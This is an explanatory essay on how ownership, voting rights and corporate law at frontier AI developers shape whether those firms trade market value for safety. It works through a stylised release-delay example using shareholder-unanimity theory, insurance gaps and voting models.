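# How corporate governance structures shape and preserve the objectives of frontier AI developers

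## Who decides what an AI company pursues?

Corporate governance is the system through which people direct a company and hold its managers to account. It matters for AI safety because private companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems, and some of those companies profess an aim besides profit. The leading builders, or frontier developers, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Each is a for-profit company or part of one. A developer's managers may sincerely want to put safety ahead of a fast release, but other people can replace them, withhold money from them or outvote them. Over time, the company will probably pursue what those people want or at least tolerate.

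### How a US company is run

In a US company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and oversees the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Shareholders can replace the directors, vote on major changes such as mergers, and sue, but they do not normally vote on whether to release a product. The company's charter and state corporate law limit what all of them can do. The charter is the founding document a company files with the state where it incorporates, which need not be where it operates. Most large US companies have chosen Delaware.

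Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie (*Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, 2026) that controlling shareholders who want to remove a chief executive usually rely on their power to replace the directors, who can then do it. At SpaceX, however, only holders of Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns nearly all of those shares.

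Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of someone who manages other people's property to act for their benefit. A director must take reasonable care to be informed before deciding, and must not use the position for private gain. When courts review an ordinary business decision, they apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The decision stands unless the person suing can rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that a director stood to profit personally. So a board that holds back an AI model for another three months of testing, because it believes an accident would hurt the company, is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over the delay.

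When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that directors' main incentives favour shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic was arguing for its own design, in which financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board, but its account of the default is standard company law. Lawyers dispute how far directors of an ordinary corporation may put outsiders ahead of shareholders' money. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Its directors have clear permission to weigh outsiders' interests, but by default shareholders still elect them.

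Shareholders' right to sue is more useful in some states than in others. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* describes two barriers that its shareholders face. A provision available under Texas law blocks suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of the stock, and an arbitration requirement rules out class actions. At Tesla, a holder of nine shares had earlier won a case cancelling Musk's 2018 pay package, though Musk got the package back on appeal.

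A share normally combines control rights, which are the powers to elect and remove directors, approve major changes and amend the charter, with cash-flow rights, which are claims on part of the company's profits or sale value. If every share has one vote and the same claim on profits, someone with 10 percent of the votes also bears 10 percent of the losses. Some companies instead issue multi-class shares, which differ in their votes, their profit rights, or both, so a shareholder's voting power can differ from their financial stake. If founders' shares have ten votes each and all others have one, founders who own one eleventh of the stock can match the votes of all the other shareholders combined.

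Such arrangements used to be unusual. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that held an initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public) in the US had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's IPO, in November 2026, separated voting power from ownership further than shares with ten votes each do. Its seven co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a single share with no claim on profits.

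### Putting a weight on harm to outsiders

An accident with an AI system could hurt people who never dealt with the company that built it. Economists call such harm an externality. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain over price and terms, the general public has no contract through which to charge a company for the risks it imposes. Anthropic said it departed from the usual corporate governance because it expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before and thought that law and social norms had not caught up with them.

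A company that takes such costs into account has a safety-weighted objective, an aim that counts harm to outsiders, at some positive weight, alongside the company's market value. To make that exact, let V be the change in market value that a plan brings about, and let H be the expected harm to outsiders that the plan averts, in the same units. The company chooses the plan with the highest value of

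V + λH

where λ (lambda) is the amount of market value the company would give up to avert one dollar of expected harm to outsiders. With λ at zero, the company practises value maximisation: it chooses the plan that gives its shares the highest total market value. With λ at one, it counts a stranger's loss as heavily as a shareholder's.

Suppose a developer has a model ready and could delay the release for further safety work. The delay costs the company 10 (read the figures as millions of dollars, if that helps). There is a 5 percent probability that an accident would otherwise occur, and in that case the delay saves the company 100 and saves outsiders 10,000. In expectation:

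- the company gains −10 + 0.05 × 100 = −5
- outsiders gain 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

The company therefore delays only if −5 + 500λ > 0, or λ > 0.01. A developer that valued a stranger's dollar at two cents of its own would wait, but a strict value maximiser would release, exposing outsiders to an expected loss of 500 to save its shareholders 5.

Very little altruism is enough to justify the delay in this case, but the amount needed depends heavily on the probability. Above 10 percent, the delay pays for itself, so even a value maximiser waits. At 1 percent the company needs a λ above 0.09, and at 0.1 percent it needs about 0.99, which is close to full concern for strangers. Two directors with identical values can therefore disagree about a release because they disagree about the odds, and outsiders who see a company release a model learn little about its λ unless they know what its managers believed.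 Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success are not at odds in most daily decisions, and that it designed the Trust mainly for extreme events. In terms of the example, this would mean that in most decisions either the delay pays for itself or outsiders have little at stake. The hard cases are those where a delay would cost the company a little money but protect strangers from a possible large loss.

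A legal duty to pay compensation could have the same effect as λ. If courts reliably made the developer pay 1 percent of outsiders' losses, its expected saving from the delay would rise by 5 and the company would break even. Governance matters most where no such duty exists, or where the damage would exceed what the company could pay. The formula also requires a monetary value for harm. There is no agreed value for the worst accidents that people in the field worry about, so part of any argument over λ is about what the 10,000 should include.

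Cash-flow rights determine how much money the people who choose a delay lose by it. If market value falls by 5, holders of a tenth of the stock lose 0.5 between them, and a trustee with no stock loses nothing. Separating voting control from cash-flow rights therefore reduces what the people in control lose by acting on a positive λ. It also reduces what they lose by departing from shareholders' interests in any other way, including empire-building and generous pay.

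### Who holds the votes at the main developers

None of the five developers leaves control to dispersed shareholders with one vote per share. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove every director. According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a special Class N share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its entire stake. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent, with no power to appoint the board, though that figure comes from a secondary account and may be out of date.

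The Anthropic entries below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares, and from Stokel-Walker's count of board seats. The xAI entries come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which SpaceX projected Musk's voting power just after its IPO. *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* (Whitehead) describes Alphabet's founders as keeping voting control with a minority of the equity. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of the votes at Meta.

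| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group PBC), not yet on the stock market | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The Foundation, on directors; by equity, no majority holder (Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%) |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; a general shareholder vote fills the other three seats | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% on general matters |
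| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through supervoting shares |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Class B shareholders elect a majority; Class A and Class B together elect the rest | Elon Musk, with about 82% |

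At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, then, a founder largely determines λ. Votes of this kind protect founders whether or not they want to spend money on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to 18 billion US dollars to resolve concerns on that subject. Some of Meta's minority shareholders apparently wanted more caution than its controller did. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the body that chooses most of the directors exists to serve a mission and has no private owners.

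### Choosing an objective, protecting it and acting on it

Knowing who holds the votes doesn't tell us how a company comes to adopt a safety-weighted objective, whether anyone can later remove it, or whether it affects decisions about real products. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, though people often treat them as the same issue.

A company's objective can be set by its voting shareholders or by its founders. In a company without special shares, shareholders set it by electing the board, and much of the theory of shareholder voting is about what results when they disagree. At Anthropic, the founders settled on a purpose early, put it in the charter, and invited investors to buy on those terms. In a draft prospectus quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic warns of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". This is good evidence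 that the company reserves the right to a λ above zero, but weaker evidence about the size of λ, since companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Protection concerns what happens after the choice. Suppose a board with a λ of 0.05 delays the release in the example, and market value falls by 5. If shareholders who prefer a λ of zero can replace the directors next spring, the company may not make such a delay again. Anthropic has several barriers against this. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, one takes effect once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that no single election can replace all the directors. Most large US companies have dropped staggered terms this century and now elect every director each year.

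Barriers to change also preserve mistakes. In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and provided that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders (a required vote share above one half) could change it without the trustees' consent. Whitehead, writing before Anthropic filed for its IPO, took that provision to mean that the founders and their main backers, Amazon and Google, kept ultimate authority. The strength of the protection depends on how large the required majority is and who owns the shares that count towards it.

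Even a well-protected objective may not affect the decision about a particular model. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final call on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a safety committee within the nonprofit has the authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told him that he had found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring such a decision to go to the board. Formal power can also fail when directors use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the episode is better evidence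 of who could remove whom than of λ.

Directors also depend on managers for information. A board with a λ of 0.05 would delay the release in the example if it believed the risk was 5 percent. It would approve the release if managers told it the risk was 1 percent, even though its objective and the votes behind it were the same.

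## When do all shareholders want the company to maximise its market value?

Shareholders in an AI developer may differ in their attitudes to risk. One may think an accident very unlikely while another dreads it. Satterthwaite (1981), in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems*, pointed out that shareholders do not always have to settle such differences by voting. If investors can trade enough kinds of securities, shareholders with very different attitudes to risk will want the same plan. Under some further conditions, that plan will also give the company's shares the highest market value.

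Who has the control rights matters mainly when this result fails. When it holds, Mark Zuckerberg and the owner of a single Meta share would pick the same release date if both cared only about their own money.

### A price for a dollar in every event

The oldest version of the argument, which the economist Irving Fisher set out in 1930, leaves out risk. Suppose two people own a company, and one wants to spend now while the other is saving for old age. If both can borrow and lend at the same interest rate, both should want the company to choose the investments with the highest present value. The first can borrow against their share of that value, and the saver can lend out their share of the proceeds. Economists call this Fisher separation, because the owners can decide what the company does separately from when to spend the proceeds.

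The same reasoning works for risk if investors can trade claims on events as freely as they borrow and lend. Suppose that for every event that could affect the company there is a claim that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and that anyone can buy or sell it at the going price. Write qₛ for today's price of a dollar in event s. Now consider a change of plan that alters the company's cash today by y₀ (negative if the change costs money) and its cash in event s by yₛ. The change in the company's market value is

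V = y₀ + Σ qₛyₛ

If the shares and the matching bundle of claims had different prices, a trader could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

Shareholder i owns a fraction aᵢ of the company. What i can spend, today and in all the possible events together, cannot exceed i's total wealth at market prices. The change of plan alters that wealth by

aᵢ × V

If V is positive, shareholder i can afford everything they could before and has money left over. Their tastes and beliefs affect what they buy with the extra wealth, but don't appear in the expression, and nobody prefers less wealth to more. So every shareholder ranks the company's plans by V.

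In the example of the delayed release, the company gives up 10 today and gains 100 if there would otherwise have been an accident. Suppose the market price of a dollar after an accident is 0.05. The delay then changes market value by −10 + 0.05 × 100 = −5. This is the same figure as before, but 0.05 is now a price, which need not match anyone's estimate of the probability of an accident.

Suppose a shareholder owns 25 percent of the stock and puts the probability of an accident at 30 percent. By her estimate, the delay for safety work is worth −10 + 30 = +20 to the company. It would cost her 2.5 and save her 25 in the event of an accident. But she can buy 25 of accident cover on the market for 1.25, half of what the delay would cost her. She therefore votes against the safety work, even though she fears accidents more than anyone, because she does better if the company releases the model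 and she buys the cover.

She will probably buy more cover than that, and each additional dollar will be worth less to her. Her personal state price is what she would pay today for one dollar received only if there is an accident, and she stops buying when it has fallen to the market price of 0.05. A shareholder who thinks accidents almost impossible sells cover until his own state price has risen to 0.05. By the time of the shareholders' meeting, everyone has the same personal state price and values the delay at −5. The managers can read the price off the market, so they don't need to ask the shareholders.

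### What spanning and competition each contribute

No real market has a price for every event. Ekern and Wilson (1974) showed in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets* that shareholders can agree without such prices if the company's decision does not alter the set of return distributions available in the economy. This condition, called spanning, means that investors can already use traded assets to obtain every payoff that the company's plan could create. For the delay, a way to save and a single claim that pays after an accident would be enough. The condition fails when a plan gives investors a kind of risk or protection that they could not get elsewhere.

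Some companies meet the condition automatically. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of this literature, describes a company that can only grow or shrink, so its payoffs in all events rise and fall in proportion. Its own shares already provide the only mixture of payoffs it can produce. Safety work falls outside this case because it lowers the payoff if all goes well and raises it after an accident.

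Ekern and Wilson also found that shareholders agree if they care only about the mean and variance of their portfolios' returns. This simplification is common in finance but works poorly for rare disasters, because it treats a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to frequent moderate swings with the same mean and variance.

Part of Fisher's argument still holds when investors can hedge only some risks. Smith (2022) shows that, under certain restrictions on an investor's preferences, the investor can still make the production decision before deciding what to buy and how much to spend, using market prices for the risks that markets cover.

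Spanning gets shareholders to agree on what a change in payoffs is worth. It does not follow that they want the highest market value, because a large enough change of plan also moves prices, and shareholders buy as well as sell. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, worked out how the two effects combine. Let aᵢ be i's holding before trading and bᵢ the holding after it. Let P be the change in the share price, so that V = P + y₀, and let Mᵢ be what the new payoffs are worth at i's personal state prices. Rearranged a little, their result is that i gains

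aᵢV + bᵢ(Mᵢ − P)

The aᵢ term is the change in i's wealth. The bᵢ term is what i gains as a continuing owner if the new payoffs are worth more to i than their market price. Spanning makes Mᵢ the same for every shareholder. For Mᵢ to equal P as well, shareholders must be able to assume that the company's decision does not change the prices of the underlying claims, a condition Grossman and Stiglitz call competitivity. When both conditions hold, the bᵢ term is zero, leaving only aᵢV.

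They also give an example where competitivity fails and all shareholders want to expand the company beyond the size that maximises its market value. Those who will go on holding their shares get a bargain, because expansion raises the share price by less than the extra output is worth to them.

Other economists found the same limit in the 1970s. Leland found in *Production Theory and the Stock Market* (1974) that the decisions best for stockholders maximise market value only in a "purely competitive" world. In *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans* (1974), Radner restated Ekern and Wilson's model and gave conditions under which the owners before trading agree, as do the owners after trading. Zierhut and Hara point out that his argument implicitly assumes competitivity.

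*On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) derives competitive behaviour from the size of companies. If each company is negligible relative to the whole economy, its shareholders want it to maximise the net market value of its shares, with or without spanning. But without spanning they may disagree about which plan achieves this, because they have to guess at prices they can't observe in any market. Two shareholders who both favour value maximisation could therefore vote differently on a release. Zierhut and Hara add that Hart's proof needs several strong assumptions about the outcome of trading, including that each plan leads to only one possible set of prices.

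Shareholders who are about to sell nearly everything want the highest share price under much weaker conditions. Their bᵢ is close to zero, so the formula reduces to roughly aᵢV. Grossman and Stiglitz associate this case with a company's early years, when a small group owns nearly all of it and wants to diversify. Founders and employees who plan to sell after an IPO are in that position. A shareholder who never trades cares only about what the plan itself is worth to them, because aᵢ equals bᵢ and the share price cancels out, leaving aᵢ(y₀ + Mᵢ).

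Grossman and Stiglitz thought that the full theory, with spanning and competitivity, was empirically false. Shareholders dispute takeovers, and voting and non-voting shares often trade at different prices, although a vote should be worth nothing if everyone wanted the same plan. This is decent evidence against unanimity in general, but a buyer might also pay for votes to extract salaries and favours, which has little to do with disagreement over risk.

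### Three shareholders without a market for accident cover

Without the claim that pays after an accident, the developer's three shareholders, A, B and C, have personal state prices of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.30 for a dollar after an accident.

| Shareholder | Holding | Personal state price | Value of the whole delay at that price | Value to the shareholder's own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.03 | −10 + 3 = −7 | −2.8 |
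| B | 35% | 0.08 | −10 + 8 = −2 | −0.7 |
| C | 25% | 0.30 | −10 + 30 = +20 | +5.0 |

A shareholder's personal state price for an event depends on how likely they think the event is and on how much a dollar would be worth to them if it happened. C's state price for an accident could therefore be 0.30 even if C thought the probability was only 5 percent. C might own many other assets that an accident would damage, so that a dollar after an accident would be worth six times as much to C as a dollar now.

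A would sell a dollar of accident cover for anything above 0.03 and C would pay up to 0.30 for it, so both would gain from trading. They still disagree over the release because nobody can write that contract. If a market opened at a price of 0.05, A would sell, B and C would buy, and all three would end up valuing the delay at −5. C, who now supports the delay, could therefore come to oppose it.

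Without the market, it isn't clear what "maximise market value" would mean, because the delay moves money from today into an event in which a dollar has no quoted price. *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (Grossman and Hart, 1979) makes the general point that when markets are incomplete, nobody can combine a firm's profits across dates and contingencies into a single index, so profit maximisation is not well defined. Magill and Shafer (1991) count the conflicting objectives of firms among the central consequences of incomplete markets.

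Drèze (1974), in *Investment Under Private Ownership*, supplied a substitute for the missing price. The company averages its shareholders' personal state prices, weighting each by the shareholder's holding after trading, and chooses the plan that is worth most at that average. Here the average is

0.40 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.115

and the delay is worth −10 + 100 × 0.115 = +1.5. The Drèze rule accepts it, even though the owners of 75 percent of the stock would rather release.

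The Drèze rule is justified by the possibility of side payments. The delay is worth 5.0 to C and costs A 2.8 and B 0.7, so if C paid A 3.3 and B 1.2, each of the three would come out 0.5 ahead. A vote weighted by shares would not account for C having more at stake than A or B. Zierhut and Hara show that a company following the Drèze rule always reaches a plan that cannot be improved in this way. No other output it could produce with the same input, combined with side payments today, would make all its final shareholders better off.

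Hart and Grossman instead weight shareholders by their holdings before trading. Shareholders have to predict how a new plan would change the share price, and since they can't infer this from the market, each uses their personal state prices to make the forecast. Each shareholder's predicted P in the formula above then equals Mᵢ, so the bᵢ term disappears, leaving aᵢ(y₀ + Mᵢ). Summing this over the original owners gives the Grossman–Hart criterion.

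If nobody trades, the two criteria agree. Suppose that A, B and C held 60, 30 and 10 percent before A sold some stock to the other two, and that their personal state prices stay fixed. With those earlier weights, the average is 0.072 and the delay is worth −2.8, so the delay fails the Grossman–Hart criterion even though it passes the Drèze criterion. For a developer about to list on the stock market, the choice of criterion is roughly a choice between running the company for the founders and early backers who are selling and for the public who are buying, and neither is obviously right.

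Both criteria are also hard for managers to apply, because managers can't observe anyone's personal state price. A shareholder whose true figure was 0.15 could claim 0.30 and get the delay. Having to pay A and B their 3.5 would discourage this, because the delay would be worth only 1.25 to that shareholder. But A and B could exaggerate their losses in turn. A listed company with many thousands of shareholders has no practical way of collecting the valuations or arranging the payments.

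These criteria also have theoretical problems. Zierhut and Hara describe an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which the original shareholders' price forecasts are biased, so all of them would gain by abandoning the Grossman–Hart plan and compensating one another. Under the Drèze rule, some economies have no equilibrium. It seems best to treat the criteria as definitions of a fair compromise among shareholders, and to be cautious about using them to predict what a company will do.

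### Do the conditions hold for a frontier developer?

Spanning is the condition that fails most clearly. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to 50 million dollars. If the example's figures are in millions, the company's own loss of 100 is already twice that limit. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the newspaper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

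Correlation between claims seems to be a bigger obstacle to insuring AI risks than the size of any one claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thought that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at a single company. But they cannot price a failure in one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once, because ordinary insurance relies on losses being mostly independent. Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed across 49 US states by mid-2026. New specialist policies are also appearing, so spanning may come to hold for moderate accidents.

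Investors can also protect themselves without insurance, for instance by buying options that pay out when AI shares fall. But shares fall for many reasons, such as a competitor releasing a better model, so options are an expensive and imprecise way to cover accidents. They also pay out only if the seller is still solvent after the accident.

Even a quoted market price would not help with the very worst events. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent. An investor who agreed would still pay nothing for a dollar delivered after everyone was dead. The personal state price of extinction is zero for every investor, however likely they think it is, so market value, the Drèze criterion and the Grossman–Hart criterion all leave it out. A shareholder might still want the delay in order to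 stay alive, but that benefit doesn't come through the shares.

*A Theoretical Foundation for the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2011) lists what the theory of complete markets also requires of the events themselves. Companies must be unable to change the events' probabilities, everyone in the economy must know and understand the events, and the events must be simple enough to verify that people can write contracts on them. Weather comes fairly close to meeting these requirements for a wheat farm. An AI developer, by contrast, changes the probability of an accident by testing, and probably knows more about it than any outsider.

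The event in the delay example is strictly a flaw in the model that would cause an accident if the company released it now. If the company delays and repairs the flaw, nobody may ever learn whether it would have caused an accident, so a contract could not pay out on that event. A contract on actual accidents would be easier to settle, but its seller would have to guess how careful the developer would be. Insurers try to find this out by testing the model in simulations before they sell a policy, which amounts to an informal audit. If they charged more to cover an untested model, the company would recover some of the value of its safety work through lower premiums.

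As for competitivity, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at 965 billion dollars in June 2026, and by its listing in November it was worth over two trillion. A company of that size is hard to call negligible, although it is still a small fraction of the world's stock-market wealth. The small number of suppliers may matter more. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine a single carmaker that must make all its cars either blue or pink. Blue cars would maximise its value, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink and accept the loss. A shareholder whose own business runs on a developer's model might likewise prefer a slower and more reliable release to a higher share price, if no other company offered anything comparable.

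Finally, shareholders live in the same world as everyone else. The derivation assumed that a change of plan affects shareholder i only through the company's payoffs. Let kᵢ be the fraction of outsiders' losses that falls on i. With the market price of 0.05, the delay is worth

−5aᵢ + 500kᵢ

to i, who favours it if kᵢ/aᵢ is above 0.01. This is the same threshold as for λ earlier. A completely selfish shareholder behaves as if λ were kᵢ/aᵢ, and this is true even with a perfect market in accident cover, because avoiding one's share of the harm costs less here than insuring it.

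The ratio varies enormously between shareholders. A founder with 10 percent of the company would gain financially from the delay only if they personally bore more than a thousandth of all outsiders' losses. An index fund with 5 percent of every listed company would gain if more than about 1 percent of those losses fell on other listed companies. If the losses fell evenly on eight billion people, anyone with less than about 25,000 dollars of shares in a two-trillion-dollar developer would be better off with the delay. So on purely financial grounds, small and diversified shareholders should want more caution than founders do, but founders have most of the votes at several of these companies.

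### Losses that the company never pays for

If investors could insure against every event, the developer were too small to move prices, and no shareholder were among the victims, the shareholders would vote unanimously for the release, however much it might harm outsiders. Zierhut and Hara stress that unanimity is not a welfare standard. A manager, unlike a social planner, cannot arrange transfers between the company and people who own no shares.

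Milton Friedman claimed that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits. Magill and colleagues accept his logic if markets make each company take account of everything it does to others, but they argue that such markets do not exist. Their later model in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) describes a large company that can spend money to make an accident less likely. If the company maximises profit, it spends too little on prevention because it ignores the losses an accident would cause its customers and workers.

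They propose that the company issue tradable rights to its customers and employees, and that its managers maximise the combined value of the rights and the shares. But they would limit the rights to well-defined groups close to the company, partly because the economist Jean Tirole objected that managers can justify almost any action by its effect on some stakeholder. They would use regulation and taxes to deal with harm that spreads widely through the economy. Most of the 10,000 in the delay example would probably be harm of that kind.

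Courts could also make the developer compensate all victims in full. The delay would then be worth −10 + 0.05 × (100 + 10,000) = +495, so even a developer that cared only about its market value would wait. But limited liability weakens this incentive. Shareholders can lose only what they put into the company, so victims can collect only what the company has left.

| Compensation the law requires | What the company has left after its own loss | Value of the delay to shareholders |
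|---|---|---|
| None | Any amount | −5 |
| Full | 50 | −2.5 |
| Full | 1,000 | +45 |
| Full | 10,000 or more | +495 |

A developer with more than 100 left to lose would choose the delay. On these figures, limited liability would make little difference to a company as rich as Anthropic or Alphabet, provided that courts enforced full compensation. However, much of a developer's market value is expected future profit, which a serious accident could destroy just as the claims arrived. Hindustan Times similarly says that the biggest developers could pay for many liabilities, but that a major incident could exceed their financial buffers.

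Debt can also make the plan that is best for the shares differ from the plan that is best for the company as a whole. Suppose the company has borrowed, and an accident that destroys 100 would wipe out the shareholders' remaining 60 and cost the lenders the other 40. Avoiding the accident then saves the shareholders only 60, so the delay is worth −10 + 0.05 × 60 = −7 to them. Grossman and Stiglitz note that once a company's financing decisions are included in the model, spanning requires essentially a full set of markets.

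Limited liability also affects which accidents a value-maximising company tries to prevent. If its shareholders have only 1,000 left to lose, they lose the same amount whether an accident costs outsiders 10,000 or 10 million, so they would pay no more to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one. If the smaller accident is more likely, the company will spend its safety budget on preventing that one.

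## What does a shareholder vote choose when shareholders disagree?

Without a market for accident cover, A, B and C disagree about whether to delay the release. Suppose they settle it by majority vote, with one vote per share. (In practice they would be choosing between two slates of directors, one of which promises the delay.) A and B, who hold 40 and 35 percent of the shares, vote against the delay, and C, who holds 25 percent, votes for it. The delay loses by 75 to 25, even though it passed the Drèze criterion.

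A shareholder favours the delay if their personal state price is above 0.10. Under the Drèze criterion, the firm would delay, because the holding-weighted average state price is 0.115. A shareholder vote would reject the delay, because the result depends on the median share when shares are ranked by their owners' state prices. That share belongs to B, whose state price is 0.08. If C's state price tripled to 0.90, the average would rise to 0.265, but nobody's vote would change.

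One share, one vote gives larger owners more votes even when a decision matters little to them. B casts 35 percent of the votes to avoid a loss of 0.7, and C casts 25 percent to gain 5.0, so B has ten times as many votes as C per unit of money at stake. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, finds simple majority voting in committees inefficient for the same reason. Cres and Tvede, in *The Dreze and Grossman-Hart criteria for production in incomplete markets*, present voting as an alternative to the hard-to-arrange side payments behind the Drèze criterion.

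Voting can also produce too much caution by the Drèze standard. If B and C both had a state price of 0.11, they would pass the delay with 60 percent of the votes. The average state price would be 0.078, and at that price the delay is worth −2.2.

### The median shareholder and the agenda

A real company could choose a shorter delay. Suppose the delay in the example lasts 90 days, every day costs the same, and testers find the worst flaws first. Specifically, suppose a delay of t days costs 10 × (t/90) and saves the company 100 × √(t/90) after an accident. A shareholder with personal state price p then prefers a delay of 2,250p² days, which is about 2 days for A, 14 days for B and 202 days for C.

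B's 14 days would beat any other length. A and B, with 75 percent, prefer it to anything longer, and B and C, with 60 percent, prefer it to anything shorter. This follows from the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black proved in 1948. As *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) summarises it, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The Drèze criterion would choose 30 days here, because C's strong preference pulls up the average.

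The theorem assumes that somebody will propose the median shareholder's favourite. *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies* (Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg, 2021) considers the case where one person, such as the chief executive, controls the agenda and the shareholders can only accept the proposal or keep the existing plan. Suppose the existing plan is to release immediately. If C controlled the agenda, C could propose a delay of just under 58 days, which B would narrowly prefer to no delay. If A controlled it, A would propose 2 days, and everyone would accept. If managers offered only 90 days or no delay, the shareholders would choose no delay. The same three people with the same shares could therefore approve anything from no delay to just under 58 days, depending on who wrote the proposal.

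Small shareholders can sometimes use the agenda too. Meirowitz and colleagues describe how the investment firm Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02 percent of Exxon Mobil's voting shares, persuaded enough other shareholders to replace three of the company's directors with candidates who acknowledged climate change.

### Why a second social aim causes trouble

A release plan sets the date, who gets access first, and which uses the developer will block. When a plan combines several choices like these, a majority may prefer some other plan no matter which one is chosen.

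Meirowitz and colleagues give a simple example. A company can pursue profit, protect the environment at some cost, or treat its workers better at a higher cost. Three investors with equal votes rank these policies as follows:

| Investor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profit | Environment | Workers |
| 2 | Environment | Workers | Profit |
| 3 | Workers | Profit | Environment |

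Two of the three prefer the workers policy to profit, two prefer the environment policy to the workers policy, and two prefer profit to the environment policy. Whichever policy the company adopts, a majority would vote to replace it. Votes among A, B and C could cycle in the same way despite their unequal holdings, since any two of them own more than half of the shares.

In the full model, a policy is a list of amounts, one for market value and one for each social aim. Every shareholder wants more of each, but shareholders weigh them differently, and the company has limited means. A policy that wastes some of those means would lose a vote to one that uses them, because everyone would prefer to have more. With market value and one social aim, the remaining policies lie along a single line, from all market value to all social aim, and the median voter's favourite wins. Michael Jensen, a finance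 professor, had argued that a company cannot logically maximise in more than one dimension. The model is a reasonable answer to this argument when the company has one additional aim.

With two or more social aims, policies vary in at least two dimensions, and there is almost never one that beats every alternative in a majority vote. This follows from a theorem that Charles Plott proved in 1967. Such a policy must be some voter's favourite, and the other voters must pair off so that the two members of each pair want to change it in exactly opposite directions. These policies are rare because a slight change in one voter's preferences can break the pairing.

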